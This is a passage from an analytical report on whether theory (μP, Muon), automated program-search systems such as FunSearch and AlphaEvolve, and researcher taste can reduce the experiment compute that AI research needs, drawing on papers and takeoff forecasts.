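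Settings still transferred because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. After a while, this shrinking balances the growth from training, and the size of each update relative to the weights depends on √(η·λ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. μP divides η by m, the factor by which the network has been widened. If λ stays the same, a network 16 times wider gets relative updates a quarter as large, which is too small. Multiplying λ by m keeps the relative updates the same size, and the learning rate then transfers well. Several teams had found by experiment that this version worked better before anyone could explain why. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that raising the learning rate more gradually can largely replace it.

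Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) give a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard scheme that lowers every learning rate as width grows. Restoring only the embeddings' learning rate nearly matched μP. Both explanations could be partly right, since the two teams compared μP with different baselines, but neither is the one μP's inventors gave.

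In one large independent test, transfer lost to a fitted formula. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The fitted formula was

best learning rate = 38.5 · N^(−0.22) · D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Doubling the model size lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. Models trained at this rate did better on knowledge tests than models with transferred settings. The test doesn't isolate μP's rule for width, because the team combined it with newer rules for depth, data and weight decay. The formula wasn't cheap either. If the team trained all four of its small models at all seven learning rates, the fit took nearly as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run.

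Developers evidently find transfer useful. Kosson and colleagues report that many open models use variants of μP and that Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4. This adoption doesn't show how much compute the developers saved compared with using a well-fitted formula.

### An optimiser derived from a matrix norm

Muon, the optimiser that spread from a small training contest to trillion-parameter models, also has a theoretical derivation. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse published it in 2024. They asked which change to a matrix of weights lowers the loss most, given a limit on how much the change can stretch any input. This greatest stretch is called the spectral norm. Any matrix of gradients can be written as

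G = U·S·Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of the gradient along each. For small steps, the best change is −η·U·Vᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal.

How much this helps depends on the gradients. If a gradient matrix has one direction of strength 10 and one of strength 0.1, equalising them makes the predicted drop in loss only 1% larger than an ordinary gradient step with the same maximum stretch would. If it has one direction of strength 10 and 999 of strength 0.1, equalising them makes the predicted drop ten times as large as the ordinary step would. A researcher has to train a network to find out which case applies, and even then the prediction covers only one small step.

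Muon's developers still had to run many experiments. They tuned the fast approximation of U·Vᵀ, and found by trial that the output layer works better with AdamW, an exception the theory didn't predict. Moonshot's later fixes for large models also came from test runs. The derivation gave researchers a promising option to try, which makes an experiment more likely to succeed, but they couldn't use it to predict how much compute the option would save.

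### When practice came first

Many useful methods had no correct explanation when researchers adopted them. Batch normalisation, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a batch of examples. Its inventors thought it worked by keeping each layer's inputs stable while earlier layers changed. In 2018, after the method had been standard in image recognition for years, Santurkar and colleagues made those inputs unstable by adding noise after the normalisation, and the networks still trained well. They argued that the method instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move.

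In a 2020 paper, Noam Shazeer tested gated layers, which multiply two transformed copies of their input together. They improved Transformers, but he didn't attempt to explain why and attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Leading language models have since used them widely. A few training runs were enough to justify adopting the method, and waiting for a theory would have delayed it.

Theory can also give exact results for networks that differ in important ways from the ones people use. In 2018, mathematicians showed that extremely wide networks with the usual scaling behave like kernel regression, a well-understood method that predicts from similarities between examples. Researchers could then calculate how such a network would train and how well it would predict. But in this limit each weight barely changes during training, so the network never learns new internal features, and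 learning them is much of what makes deep learning work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that these calculations often overestimate how much data real networks need.

However, the failure led researchers to find that dividing the output layer's weights by the network's width, instead of by the square root of the width, restores feature learning. μP builds on that change, so the kernel work eventually saved compute, though not in a way anyone had planned.

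### Is a theory of deep learning forming?

Simon and colleagues argue that these results are early parts of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict averages over a whole network, such as its loss, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, the limits of infinite width and depth, scaling laws, μP, and the similar internal features that different networks learn. They think a network is easier to study than most complex systems because researchers know all its equations and can record every value in it.

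They concede that theory so far plays little part in everyday practice. One of their ten open problems is to predict scaling-law exponents from the data and the network's design, which no method can yet do reliably. Laboratories would need very accurate predictions, because even a small error in the exponents greatly changes the predicted scale at which one recipe overtakes another.

Sceptics accept many of the results but doubt that they explain what matters. *Quick paper review*, an Alignment Forum post, calls learning mechanics a theory of important aspects of deep learning, not the whole. One reply argues that theorists should study data instead, because sophisticated theory has had so much trouble connecting with frontier models. In the discussion of *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, another sceptic says researchers have only a rudimentary account of how training produces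 capable systems. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is necessary and treat it as part of the same project.

A partial theory may be enough to save compute. μP, the most useful result so far, describes only how a few settings should change with model size. But if most progress now comes from better data, a theory that leaves data out can replace only a minority of the runs.

### What stronger mathematics would change

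AI systems that are good at mathematics could produce derivations much faster and check them more carefully. Simon and colleagues doubt that AI working alone will suddenly solve deep learning theory. They expect breakthroughs to come from human experts working with AI, at least for a while.

The history of μP suggests that better mathematics would solve some problems but not others. An AI system could have found the error in the depth rules by checking the derivation. It could probably also extend the existing proofs. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers simplified networks without the non-linear steps that real ones use, and tests more realistic networks only by experiment. But the assumption about how updates add up failed because of how people train language models, and only measurement could have revealed that.

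Researchers can record such measurements during runs the laboratory is already doing, so an agent could propose an approximation, compare it with existing records and revise it many times before requesting a new run. This would use far more research labour but only a little more experiment compute. The approximation could still hold in every recorded run and fail in a larger one.

### Evidence at frontier scale

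In a convincing test, a laboratory would choose one set of settings from theory and another from its usual fitted curves, record both choices, and then train large models with each. The comparison would also have to include the compute used for the small runs behind the fitting. If fitting takes 10% of the final run's compute and theory reduces this to 2%, theory saves compute only if its settings waste less than 8% of the final run relative to the fitted settings. Nobody has published such a comparison near frontier scale, where even one extra run is very expensive.

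Cases where theory and small runs disagree would be the most informative. When they agree, theory can at most make the small runs unnecessary, and those take little compute. If theory repeatedly and correctly predicted that ideas that lose in small runs would win in large ones, laboratories could skip many of the mid-sized runs they now need to confirm scale-dependent ideas.

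## In AI discovery systems, how much comes from volume and how much from judgement?

Laboratories still have to test most of their ideas because no theory can yet reliably predict which ones will work. They can get more successes by testing more ideas or by starting with better ones. Some recent AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics and computing by testing thousands or even millions of programs. If they succeed because they run so many tests, the same method would be very expensive in AI research, where a single test may be a whole training run.

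### Proposing and scoring programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch set the pattern for most later systems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe it as a loop. A person first writes an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidate solutions, and a simple starting program. FunSearch then

1. picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores;
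2. shows them to a language model and asks for a better version;
3. runs the new program and scores it;
4. stores the program if it works, and repeats.

FunSearch never changes the language model's parameters, so the search improves only because the prompts contain increasingly good programs. It keeps several populations of programs apart so that they don't all converge on one idea. Every four hours, it clears the worse half of these populations and restarts each one from a top program in a surviving population.

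FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each dimension, where no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, an even chance of success takes 24 runs, and a 95% chance takes just over 100.

The team could make so many attempts because each test took little compute. In a typical set-up, 15 machines generated programs with the language model and 150 ordinary processors scored them. The results took on the order of a million programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, and found that the exact choice made little difference. They think of the model as a source of varied programs with an occasional interesting idea. This is good evidence that much of the progress came from volume,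 at least with the models of 2023.

Human judgement still contributed. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a gain four and a half times as large as the first.

### The price of volume

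Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time. Those attempts take 17 hours of computing if each is a one-minute test on an ordinary processor, but 100,000 chip-hours if each is a training run of 100 chip-hours. Raising p to 0.01 gives about the same chance of success with 100 attempts, and so with a tenth of the computing. A system that always chose a successful experiment would need only one run.

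A model that makes better proposals usually charges more for each one, so the best choice depends on the price of a test. On average,

cost of one success = (cost of a proposal + cost of a test) ÷ p

Suppose a proposal from a small model costs 1 cent and succeeds 0.1% of the time, while one from a large model costs 20 cents and succeeds 0.5% of the time.

| Cost of one test | Cost per success, small model | Cost per success, large model |
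|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $11 | $40 |
| 3.75 cents | $47.50 | $47.50 |
| $200 (100 chip-hours at $2) | $200,010 | $40,040 |

The small model is better value only when a test costs less than about 4 cents, or roughly a minute of chip time. The choice of a fast model in FunSearch was therefore reasonable, but a laboratory whose tests are training runs should almost always pay for better proposals.

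The formula for repeated sampling overstates the benefit of more attempts if the model cannot solve some of the problems. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.002 for half of a set of problems and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.001, but 1,000 attempts at each problem solve only 43% of them, and no number of attempts solves more than half.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, uses the same loop with stronger models. It can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed one short function (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Its prompts can include research papers and detailed test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, makes many quick proposals, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes occasional better ones.

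According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch used millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and improves with better models. They consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours testing each program. At that rate, a thousand tests take 100,000 compute-hours and a million would take 100 million. AlphaEvolve also runs the tests that need little compute first, and runs the more demanding ones only on programs that pass.

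On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases, beat it in about 20% and fell short in the rest. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

Counting samples understates the amount of searching in some of this work. On many of the mathematical problems, each program that AlphaEvolve wrote was a search routine with a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. A thousand such programs do about 280 hours of ordinary searching, using methods the language model designed.

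Novikov and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. On matrix multiplication, the results were clearly worse when they used only a small model, left background information out of the prompts, or always started from the same initial program. The small-model result is evidence that judgement matters, though it comes from only three runs per setting.

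The last ablation shows the value of building on earlier successes. Suppose a solution needs two changes, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each in any attempt. It would find both at once in about one of every 10,000 attempts. If the first change alone raises the score, the system can keep it and then look for the second, so it needs about 200 attempts on average. AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication program took 15 successive changes. Like the greedy rule for choosing experiments, this method fails when changes help only in combination.

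### Elaborate search and simple sampling

Sakana AI designed ShinkaEvolve to need even fewer samples. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tested it on packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii. It beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 samples, whereas similar systems typically need thousands on this problem. ShinkaEvolve favours high-scoring programs that it hasn't often tried to improve, and it rejects near-copies of old programs before testing them. It also learns which of several language models makes the most useful changes. In their ablations, always building on the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, and ignoring earlier results did worst.

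Part of ShinkaEvolve's efficiency came from its prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that the default prompt contains expert advice, such as which optimisation software to use and where to put the larger circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this advice, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

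Gideoni and colleagues then gave ShinkaEvolve and two much simpler methods the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. One method, which prompts the model for new programs from scratch and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so these counts could easily have been somewhat different.

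On the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the two simple sampling methods reached 438 in 11 dimensions and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, both far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, but the design of the search may matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that, with equal budgets, another evolutionary system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems.

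Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tried a compromise that keeps only the best program so far and asks the model for hundreds of edits to it. On circle packing, this method clearly beat repeated edits of the original program and set a new record among published methods in under five hours on eight chips. It also got the best single result on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, a question about functions where lower is better. On a third problem, all methods did about equally well.

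The new circle-packing record is only about three parts in a billion higher than the old one, too small a difference to be much evidence of which system is better. The number of samples is more informative. Beck and colleagues took 7,168 samples (14 rounds of 512), nearly 50 times as many as ShinkaEvolve's 150, though they weren't trying to minimise samples and used a different model. This difference hardly matters when each test takes seconds. If each test took 100 chip-hours, ShinkaEvolve's run would use 15,000 chip-hours and Beck and colleagues' more than 700,000, so elaborate search could still be worthwhile for training experiments.

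### Training the model on one problem

TTT-Discover also changes the model itself. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem while the model was trying to solve it. Because one excellent solution is enough, TTT-Discover gives most weight to the best attempts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score.

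On the minimum-overlap problem, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. It also wrote a program for an H100 chip that finished a standard calculation in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The model made 25,600 attempts per problem, and each training run cost about $500, or about 2 cents per attempt. If every attempt also needed a test of 100 chip-hours at $2 per chip-hour, the tests would cost about $5 million per problem.

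Beck and colleagues got the opposite result with a different training method, which makes random changes to the model's parameters and moves towards those that score well. The average program improved but the best one got worse, even when they scored each change by the best of eight attempts. It is therefore unclear how much of TTT-Discover's success comes from learning during the search.

### Choosing what to search

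People still make many of the most important choices before the search begins. On an inequality from mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

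In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve and other tools on 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues recount that the search could get stuck where a better formulation, or a pointer to a relevant theorem, would have led to an improved bound. More samples won't reliably fix this kind of failure.

Accounts differ widely on how much human work this takes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the team set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. When such a search succeeds, the p in the formula reflects the experts' judgement as well as the model's.

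### Searches that saved Google compute

AlphaEvolve has also improved Google's own computing. An early version wrote a short rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, or the reverse, and the new rule reduces the capacity wasted this way. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

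AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used to train Gemini. This made them 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that they had taken about a twentieth of that time. The change saves about 10,000 chip-hours per million, enough for 100 experiments of 100 chip-hours each.

Neither search needed a training run to test a proposal. For Borg, the team used a simulator with records of past workloads. For the matrix multiplications, the team timed each program on real chips. The new program does the same mathematics as the old one, so it doesn't change what Gemini learns. Search of this kind can save experiment compute while using very little of it. But faster code and better scheduling can save only so much, and most changes to data or training methods need a training run to test.

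### Using training runs as the evaluator

Lange and colleagues did try ShinkaEvolve on such a change. Developers of mixture-of-experts models add a term to the loss to stop the model from using some of its component networks too much and others too little, and ShinkaEvolve searched for a better term. Each test trained a 556-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, which took so much compute that they limited the search to 30 iterations. The term it found did better than a widely used one in models with 2.7 billion parameters.

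The 30 small runs took about 3 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. That is slightly less than Barnett's figure for the original Transformer experiments. This is encouraging evidence that a system with good proposals can succeed with few training runs. However, the search started from the widely used term and only added to it. The team ran its ablations on circle packing, so they don't show whether simple sampling would have found an equally good term.

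Noise also makes volume less useful when the evaluator is a training run. If a laboratory tests 1,000 equally good recipes, the one that looks best will on average appear 3.24 standard deviations better than it really is. With the random spread between small runs reported in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, that amounts to a false saving of about 9 log points. A system that builds on its best result so far would then be building on a recipe that is no better than the others.

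Gideoni and colleagues saw this problem when automated methods designed procedures for answering mathematics contest questions. The winning procedures' accuracy fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions, compared with about 5% for a majority vote over repeated answers. They recommend retesting only the top fifth of candidates, which takes about half as much compute as testing every candidate more thoroughly.

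### How to separate volume from judgement

FunSearch worked about equally well with different language models, and simple sampling often does as well as carefully designed search. This could mean that volume matters more than judgement, and that a laboratory should run as many attempts as it can. But simple sampling may work so well because the model already makes good proposals, which leaves little for carefully designed search to add.

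Beck and colleagues found a little evidence for the second reading. On the minimum-overlap problem, they replaced a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with gpt-oss-20b, a model of similar size. Their best result improved from 0.380898 to 0.380882, closing about 70% of the gap to TTT-Discover. The fall from millions of samples in FunSearch to thousands in AlphaEvolve also fits this reading, although AlphaEvolve's designers changed much more than the model. Training better models takes huge amounts of compute, so the judgement may still come from scale. But developers train a model only once, and every later search can then use fewer experiments.

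To compare volume with judgement directly, researchers could give weak and strong models the same problem, prompt, starting program and search rule, then track each model's best score as the number of tests grows. If the weak model matches the strong one after 20 times as many tests, then 20 times the volume makes up for its weaker judgement. If its scores level off below the strong model's, more tests can't make up the difference. The problems should be newer than the models' training data, since a strong model might otherwise remember the answer. For at least one problem, the tests should be training runs, and the winning recipes should be checked at a larger scale.

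Researchers should compare average scores across many runs instead of counting records, because records are rare. FunSearch has a one-in-35 chance of finding the 512-point cap set, so researchers would need about 780 runs with each model to show with 80% power that a better model doubles that chance.

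## How much do researchers differ in what they get from an experiment?

Some researchers produce many times as much as their colleagues, but they may also run many more experiments, so you can't tell from a count of discoveries who has better judgement. Similarly, a weak language model can sometimes make as many discoveries as a strong one by running more tests.

### Papers and patents

In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. If this law held exactly, 61% of authors would publish one paper and 6% ten or more.

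William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, studied the output of staff at several research laboratories in 1957. He found that the logarithm of a researcher's output roughly followed a bell curve, which is what one would expect if output is the product of several factors. Shockley listed eight things a researcher must do to publish a paper:

1. think of a good problem;
2. work on it effectively;
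3. recognise a worthwhile result;
4. decide when to stop and write it up;
5. write well;
6. learn from criticism;
7. submit the paper to a journal;
8. persist with the changes the journal asks for.

If output is proportional to the product of these eight abilities, someone who is 50% better at each produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

Suppose being 50% better than the median is one standard deviation for each ability, so about one researcher in six is at least that good at any given step. If the abilities are independent, only one in 2.5 million is that good at all eight. But other combinations give about the same product, such as being three times as good at three steps and average at the rest. About one researcher in 430 would therefore produce at least 26 times as much as the median, which doesn't require a large advantage in any single ability.

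### Luck and reputation

A few people could also write a large share of the papers even if everyone were equally able. In 1955, the economist Herbert Simon showed how patterns like Lotka's arise when success leads to more success. Suppose that new authors write a third of all papers, and that existing authors write the rest in proportion to how many they have already published. In the long run, 60% of authors have one paper and 4% have ten or more, which is close to Lotka's law.

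An AI researcher who has an early success may get more staff and a larger share of the chips, and so produce more results. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. A few years later, their record would look much the same whether the first success came from skill or luck.

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck in 2016, using the citations that scientists' papers received. In their model,

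impact of a paper = Q × p

where Q is a number that stays the same throughout a scientist's career and p is luck, drawn afresh for every paper from the same distribution for everyone. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence. Scientists who published more had more chances of a big success, but those with a higher Q did better with each chance.

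Luck can hide a large difference in Q for a long time. Suppose one scientist's Q is twice another's, and one standard deviation of luck multiplies or divides a paper's impact by 2.7. A paper by the higher-Q scientist then has more impact than one by the other only 69% of the time. With 20 papers each, the higher-Q scientist has the higher average log impact about 99% of the time.

Even Q measures more than skill. A famous scientist's paper may attract more citations than the same paper by an unknown scientist, and a well-equipped laboratory can run experiments that others can't. If these advantages last a whole career, they raise Q just as skill does.

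### Output per person and output per experiment

The studies of papers and citations measure what people produce. To learn how far skill can make up for compute, one needs to know what they get from each experiment:

output per person = (experiments per person) × (output per experiment)

If a star researcher produces ten times as much as a colleague but has six times the compute, the star gets only 1.7 times as much from each unit of compute. Of Shockley's eight steps, mainly the first three affect what a researcher learns from an experiment, and the other five have more to do with turning results into publications. Someone 50% better at each of the first three gets about 3.4 times as much from each experiment.

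Measuring researchers' output per experiment directly requires giving them equal compute, which is rarely done. The public contest that led to Muon records who contributed each improvement, but not how many runs that person needed to find it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) came closer to the right design. It recruited 24 experts to provide a standard for testing AI systems. At least two experts attempted each of eight research tasks, with 40 hours on one H100 chip per attempt. The experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so differences in programming skill mattered less.

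Jaffe and Sherburn define skill as compute efficiency, so a researcher who reaches the same score with half the compute has twice the skill. They used the best human attempt on each task as their standard. With only about three experts per task, luck could explain much of the difference between experts, so a study of how much researchers differ would need many more attempts.

The experts' records show that the strongest of them used their first experiment to measure the random variation between runs. They later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. This takes some compute at the start, but it stops a researcher from building on false improvements.

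### What AI researchers estimate

Without such measurements, forecasters have asked AI researchers to guess. The survey of eight people that Davidson cited compared a company staffed entirely by its best researchers with one staffed entirely by median ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give the exact ratio as 6.25 and attribute a factor of 3.25 to research taste, which they define to include drawing correct conclusions from results. Better engineering would account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

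The 3.25 figure is closer to output per experiment than any count of papers, because it leaves out engineering and assumes the same compute. But the eight respondents were friends of the forecasters, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they were judging colleagues by their records. If the "best" researcher in a company owes that record partly to luck, their answers overstate how much researchers differ in taste.

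A real company already employs its best researchers alongside median ones, and probably gives the best a large say in which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it is halfway between the two imaginary companies on a logarithmic scale. Raising everyone to the level of the best would then speed it up by a factor of √6.25, or 2.5. By the same rule, raising only taste would speed it up by a factor of 1.8.

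The right figure depends on who is being replaced. If AI systems as good as the best human researcher replace a company's present staff, the gain is 2.5. If AI systems that match the median human already do all the research, and a new version matches the best human, every copy improves at once and the gain is 6.25.

Davidson first used 2.5 in a calculation of the second kind, then corrected it after a reader pointed out the difference. He was estimating how much faster research would go if AI researchers had the benefit of ten times as much effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute. The correction raised his answer from 1.5 to 2.2 times. That was still well below the factor of 4 that his own model implied, so he thought he might have given too much weight to gains in ability.

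### From 3.7 times to 50 times

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a later, more detailed simulation by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, the AI Futures Model. In this model, the pace of research is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which depends on labour and compute. Better taste therefore makes every experiment more productive, whereas the economists' formula would count it only as additional labour.

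The modellers assume that the logarithm of human taste follows a bell curve. Based on a survey of 12 people, they set the taste of the best researcher in 1,000 at 3.7 times the median. That researcher is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so taste rises about 1.5-fold with each standard deviation:

taste = 3.7^(z/3.1)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the median. The model applies the same formula to AI systems and assumes that z rises by a fixed amount each time effective training compute doubles. An AI system about nine standard deviations above the human median is three times as far above it as the best human, so its taste is 3.7³, or about 50 times the median.

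No human is nine standard deviations above the median, since a bell curve would put fewer than one person in a billion billion there. One way to check the extrapolation is to use the hit-rate ceiling, which is 1 divided by the hit rate. For each level of taste, the last column of the table gives the highest hit rate a median researcher could have if someone is to reach that level only by choosing better among equally valuable ideas.

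| Standard deviations above the median | Taste compared with the median | Highest possible hit rate for a median researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (best tenth) | 1.7 | 58% |
| 3.1 (best in 1,000) | 3.7 | 27% |
| 6.2 | 14 | 7% |
| 9.3 | 51 | 2% |

If a tenth of a median researcher's experiments succeed, choosing experiments perfectly can increase progress by at most a factor of 10. A factor of 50 would also require ideas that are worth more when they succeed. An AI system might well have such ideas, but a survey about human colleagues can't show how much better its ideas would be.

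Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, raised a similar doubt in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, saying he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. The modellers replied that the full model limits taste, so it grows more slowly at high levels than the simple formula does. They think the formula is a good approximation near the human range.

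In support, the modellers cited their survey of 12 respondents. By the respondents' estimates, taste rises by about the same factor per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, which is what the formula predicts. But the modellers warned against relying much on so small a survey, and it also doesn't cover levels of taste that no respondent has seen in a colleague.

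Kwa also questioned how the model combines the taste of different people. It takes a simple average, which for this bell curve is only 1.09 times the median. Replacing everyone with the best researcher would then raise a company's taste 3.4-fold. Under the halfway rule from *Takeoff Forecast*, the gain would be √3.7, or 1.9. Kwa expects the best researchers to count for more than they do in a simple average, because they set the direction for others. If so, companies already get much of the benefit of their best people's taste, and AI systems that only match those people would add less than the model predicts. The modellers agreed that another way of combining taste might be better, but they hadn't had time to change the model.

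Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed more boldly in *Takeoff Forecast* that the best possible experiment selection is at least 1,000 times better than that of the top humans. They argued that taste shows no sign of levelling off among the best researchers and that humans are probably not close to the limits of intelligence, though they described some of this reasoning as highly speculative. The first argument is reasonable if the surveys are right, but it supports only a modest extrapolation.

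These guesses strongly affect forecasts. In 38% of the AI Futures Model's simulations, better taste alone is enough to keep AI research accelerating, with each doubling of its speed taking less time than the one before. That result depends on the ratio between top and median researchers, how quickly AI systems gain taste, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Why companies pay so much for stars

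Kokotajlo and Lifland also cite differences in pay as evidence that researchers differ greatly in taste. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts pay at roughly $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and more than $30 million for a star at a leading company. Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million when trying to hire from OpenAI. If pay were proportional to skill, stars would be hundreds of times better than postdocs.

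But pay can differ far more than skill does. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and hiring more people can't make up for lower quality. Actors in the top tenth of their profession earn at least 4.2 times the median, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers, because millions of people can watch the same film but a driver can drive only one truck at a time.

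AI research meets both conditions. One improvement to a model can benefit hundreds of millions of users. A company also has compute for only a limited number of large experiments, so it can't replace one excellent researcher with two good ones who choose experiments less well. In Epoch AI's example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher would get three useful insights from them, and a very good researcher would get two.

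That edge is worth more when the compute budget is larger. If each experiment costs $10 million, the very good researcher needs five more experiments, or $50 million, to match the star. At $100,000 per experiment, the same edge is worth $500,000. The star is 1.5 times as good in both cases, but the company running the more expensive experiments could sensibly offer a premium 100 times as large. A rise in star pay may therefore mean only that compute budgets have grown.

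Star researchers' high pay has other causes too. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize will pay a lot for a slightly better chance of winning. A new recruit may know the results of expensive experiments that the new employer hasn't run, which is valuable whatever the recruit's taste. Many stars also manage teams, and companies may misjudge how much better stars are. On the other hand, if many researchers were equally good, each would add less and competition would lower their pay. High pay is good evidence that companies expect stars to be valuable, but it can't show how much more a star gets from each experiment.

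### Companies with a tenth of the compute

Companies with little compute provide a rough natural test of the surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a frontier company with a tenth of its compute would progress at 40% of its usual speed. They lowered this from 60%, the median answer in a poll of six AI safety researchers, because frontier research needs more compute. If this guess and the estimate of 3.25 for taste are both right, a company with a tenth of the compute and the best taste would progress 1.3 times (3.25 × 0.4) as fast as one with full compute and median taste, so skilled researchers could make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

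Some Chinese companies seem to have come close to doing so. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, with OpenAI's earlier o1. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, yet the two performed similarly on some benchmarks. DeepSeek had also developed multi-head latent attention and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which Epoch AI considers signs of great research taste. A shortage of compute may encourage this kind of work, because a company with smaller training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

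But OpenAI had already shown with o1 that reasoning models were possible, so DeepSeek didn't have to discover this. Several other companies also followed OpenAI within months. Knowing that a line of research can succeed raises the hit rate of everyone who tries it afterwards, even if the first company publishes few details. For example, a small academic team came fairly close to the performance of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before its full methods were public.

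Companies with more compute can also copy from those with less by reading their published work. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments, which still take up much of MiniMax's and Z.ai's compute.

The more serious confound is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's stronger one, and so benefits from the rival's experiments without running them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

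Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though the evidence is poor. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, it saved several-fold in initial training compute on a test of scientific knowledge, but a hundredfold or more on a mathematics test. Suppose a company matches a rival with ten times its compute, and distillation accounts for a factor of 3 to 6. That leaves a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 for everything else, including copied ideas, so the company's own skill could explain only part of that remainder.

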